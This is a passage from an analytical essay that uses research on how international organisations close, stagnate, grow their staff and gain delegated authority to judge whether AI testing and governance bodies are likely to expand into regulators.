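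Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the interests of powerful states, doubt that any of this matters much. They argue that powerful states create organisations for their own ends, control the money and senior appointments, and can leave. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Members have held down the IAEA's budget, one American decision ended the talks on biological weapons inspections, and the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments.

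Staff sometimes resist funding cuts. When the United States said in 2018 it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's officials lobbied other governments to pledge more, according to *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020). But those officials were trying to keep existing work going, which is probably easier than winning new powers from a hostile government.

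### How many close

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. They lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades. Governments dissolved 58, let 48 fade away, and merged or replaced 101. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. That figure is low partly because few organisations have an expiry date, but together with the repeated renewals of the Financial Action Task Force, it is a reason not to rely on an expiry date to end an organisation.

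Technical bodies are among the more durable international organisations. Her estimates imply that an organisation doing technical or scientific work had about a 40 per cent lower risk of ending at any given age than an otherwise similar economic one. She found the same pattern in the First World War and its aftermath. Of the 19 technical organisations that existed in 1914, 17 survived, compared with 14 of the other 28.

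When a technical body ends, governments are more likely to replace or merge it than to drop the work. In 1902 several governments set up a secretariat to standardise the names of medicines. It had only nine members when the war cut off its funds and made travel difficult, and it soon stopped work. After 1948 the much larger WHO took on the task, so anyone who objected to international standards for medicines would still have lost. Someone worried about AI governance should therefore track the tasks as well as the institutions.

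Her count leaves out most of the bodies that resemble the AI ones. She included only organisations that states had founded directly, with at least three members, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The IAEA qualifies, but the Network has no secretariat, and other international bodies created Codex, the climate panel and the AI panel. She mentions an earlier study of 1981 to 1992, which found that bodies created by other organisations ended at a significantly higher rate. The 39 per cent figure may therefore be too low for bodies like the AI panel, though about a decade of evidence isn't enough to be sure.

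### How many carry on without achieving much

An organisation can also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, distance and shared history would predict. Active organisations whose members traded less than that were zombies. An organisation was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard directory, omitted it or listed it as inactive. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Organisations could move between groups, so these shares describe the period as a whole.

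Trade is a rough measure, because it depends on many things that a secretariat can't influence. It can also make an organisation that has changed its purpose look like a failure. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to promote trade, achieved little of that. In 1990 it turned to security, intervened in Liberia's civil war, and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Judged by trade, it would look stagnant despite this large expansion. Gray knew of this problem and ran further tests to allow for it. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray treats change as a separate condition, alongside life, stagnation and decline, and compares each organisation with its own past. That would capture the West African case better, but it would not show who decided on the change.

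Gray explains the differences by staffing. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had real freedom to act and if their headquarters were in cities where able officials would want to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives diplomats posted there for hardship. The finding gives the objection some support, because the independence that makes a secretariat effective also gives it room to pursue its own aims. A government that wants a body to produce excellent tests but never seek influence may find it hard to get both.

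### Whether staff numbers matter

Debre and Dijkstra looked for features that helped organisations survive between 1815 and 2014, using a sample of 150 from a list of 534. By the end of that period, 89 were still running, 36 had died, and other organisations had replaced or absorbed the remaining 25. Staff size made the biggest difference. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a 77 to 90 per cent lower risk of death, depending on the statistical model.

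Only four of the larger organisations died. War or political upheaval ended three of them: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth, a computing body called the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing fast and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, was competing with it. A later paper, *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022), identified 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, but major organisations still died at a much lower rate than minor ones.

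A large staff may not be what keeps an organisation alive, because powerful governments may pay for large staffs in the organisations they intend to keep. The 2020 paper leaves this open. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and when they found no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, they classed the organisation as small. Organisations that failed early tend to leave thinner records, so this could exaggerate the effect of staff size on survival.

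The study was about survival, but it also tracked whether small secretariats became large. Most did not. Six organisations grew past 50 staff, and only two went far beyond that. This counts against the first step of the objection, in which a modest body gains staff and money, though the study measured staff and not tasks. However, one of the two is a good example for critics. It was the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments replaced in 1995 with the WTO, whose rules gave Codex standards their legal weight.

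### How much authority governments have handed over

The best evidence on formal powers is *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017), which scored 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010 on how far independent bodies, such as secretariats and courts, set the agenda, take final decisions and settle disputes. Scores run from 0, where governments control everything, to 1, where they control nothing. Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.24, mostly after 1992. The researchers compare the later part of this rise to replacing occasional arbitration between states with a permanent court that private parties can use. Governments also became somewhat more willing to decide by vote instead of consensus.

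Of the 76 organisations, 27 kept the same score for independence throughout. Of the 49 whose scores changed, 44 gained authority overall, as critics would expect, but the gains were modest on average. The researchers also found almost no link between how much authority an organisation had and how much its authority changed, and concluded that delegation "does not appear to feed on itself". This is evidence against the idea that each new power makes the next one easier to get, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers compared organisations with one another and did not follow what happened after each gain.

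Governments rarely give up the final decision. In more than 21,000 coded decisions, the researchers found only two secretariats that ever made it. Since 2004, the Commonwealth's secretariat has decided what to do about members that do not pay. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community set the budget and settled some policy questions between 1952 and 1967. It was close to the international regulator that critics fear, because it could fine coal and steel companies. But governments gave it those powers in its founding treaty, so it did not acquire them gradually.

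The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, changed less visibly. Its rules used to take effect only when two-thirds of its members had ratified them, which became harder as more countries joined. Since 1972 it has also used tacit consent, which treats a government as having accepted a rule unless it objects by a deadline. Members agreed to this openly, but it shifted the effort from governments that want a rule to governments that want to avoid it. A similar clause in a draft AI treaty would be a sign that its rules could later expand without each government's active approval.

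The scores can't distinguish mission creep from authorised expansion. They measure formal rules, which members normally have to change themselves, so most of the rise is probably authorised. The scores would miss any influence that officials gain without a rule change.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2015) argues that governments delegate to reduce the effort of cooperating, which is greater in large organisations with many tasks. The online appendix to *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) argues that organisations take on new policy areas more easily when their members share a sense of community. If that is right, a small group of like-minded governments is more likely to widen its AI work than a UN forum open to all 193 members, although most American complaints have been about the General Assembly.

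### Informal bodies and the missing rate

Few of these counts include informal bodies such as the Network. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) uses data on formal and informal organisations, starting in 1950, to examine why governments choose informal ones. Roger argues that they let independent officials in powerful states run their own international activities, and let politicians get round opponents at home. Ted Cruz complained about this kind of behaviour when he objected to the American agreement with Britain on AI testing, which Congress had not seen. On this account, voters in a powerful country have more reason to watch their own officials than an international secretariat. Roger does not explain what happens to informal bodies after governments create them.

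None of these studies gives the share of preparatory bodies that later became regulators. To work it out, a researcher would have to list every body that governments set up to study or test something, including those that closed after one report, then follow each for several decades and record who approved every new power. Even then, some cases would still be unresolved, as the test-ban commission's is after 30 years.

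Using 44 out of 76 in place of this rate would be a mistake, because an organisation's score can rise without the organisation getting any closer to licensing companies. For example, a stronger court for disputes between member states raises the score. Many of the 76 also had powers from the start that the Network and the UN panel lack.

### Withdrawals and budget cuts

The data on organisations end between 2010 and 2015, so they miss the present contraction. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of the year. The order that took it out of the climate panel named 31 bodies linked to the UN. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the General Assembly approved a UN budget for 2026 about 7 per cent smaller than the previous year's. The AI panel has no separate money for its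 UN staff support, so budget cuts can limit its work without any government voting against it.

Earlier withdrawals suggest that most of these organisations will survive. Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that a single country's exit rarely hastens an organisation's end. Several exits can hasten it, while the departure of a region's dominant power may lead to reform or bring members back. UNESCO survived American withdrawals in 1984 and 2018. But the study's data stop in 2014 and do not cover a major funder leaving dozens of bodies at once. Closures have also come in waves. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 5 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s, when the Cold War order broke up.

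The United States remains in the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, the bodies that put the most pressure on other countries, probably because it has so much influence in both. The threat of American exit may therefore restrain organisations that the United States dislikes, but it does little to restrain those it finds useful. A small country on the task force's grey list cannot make a similar threat.
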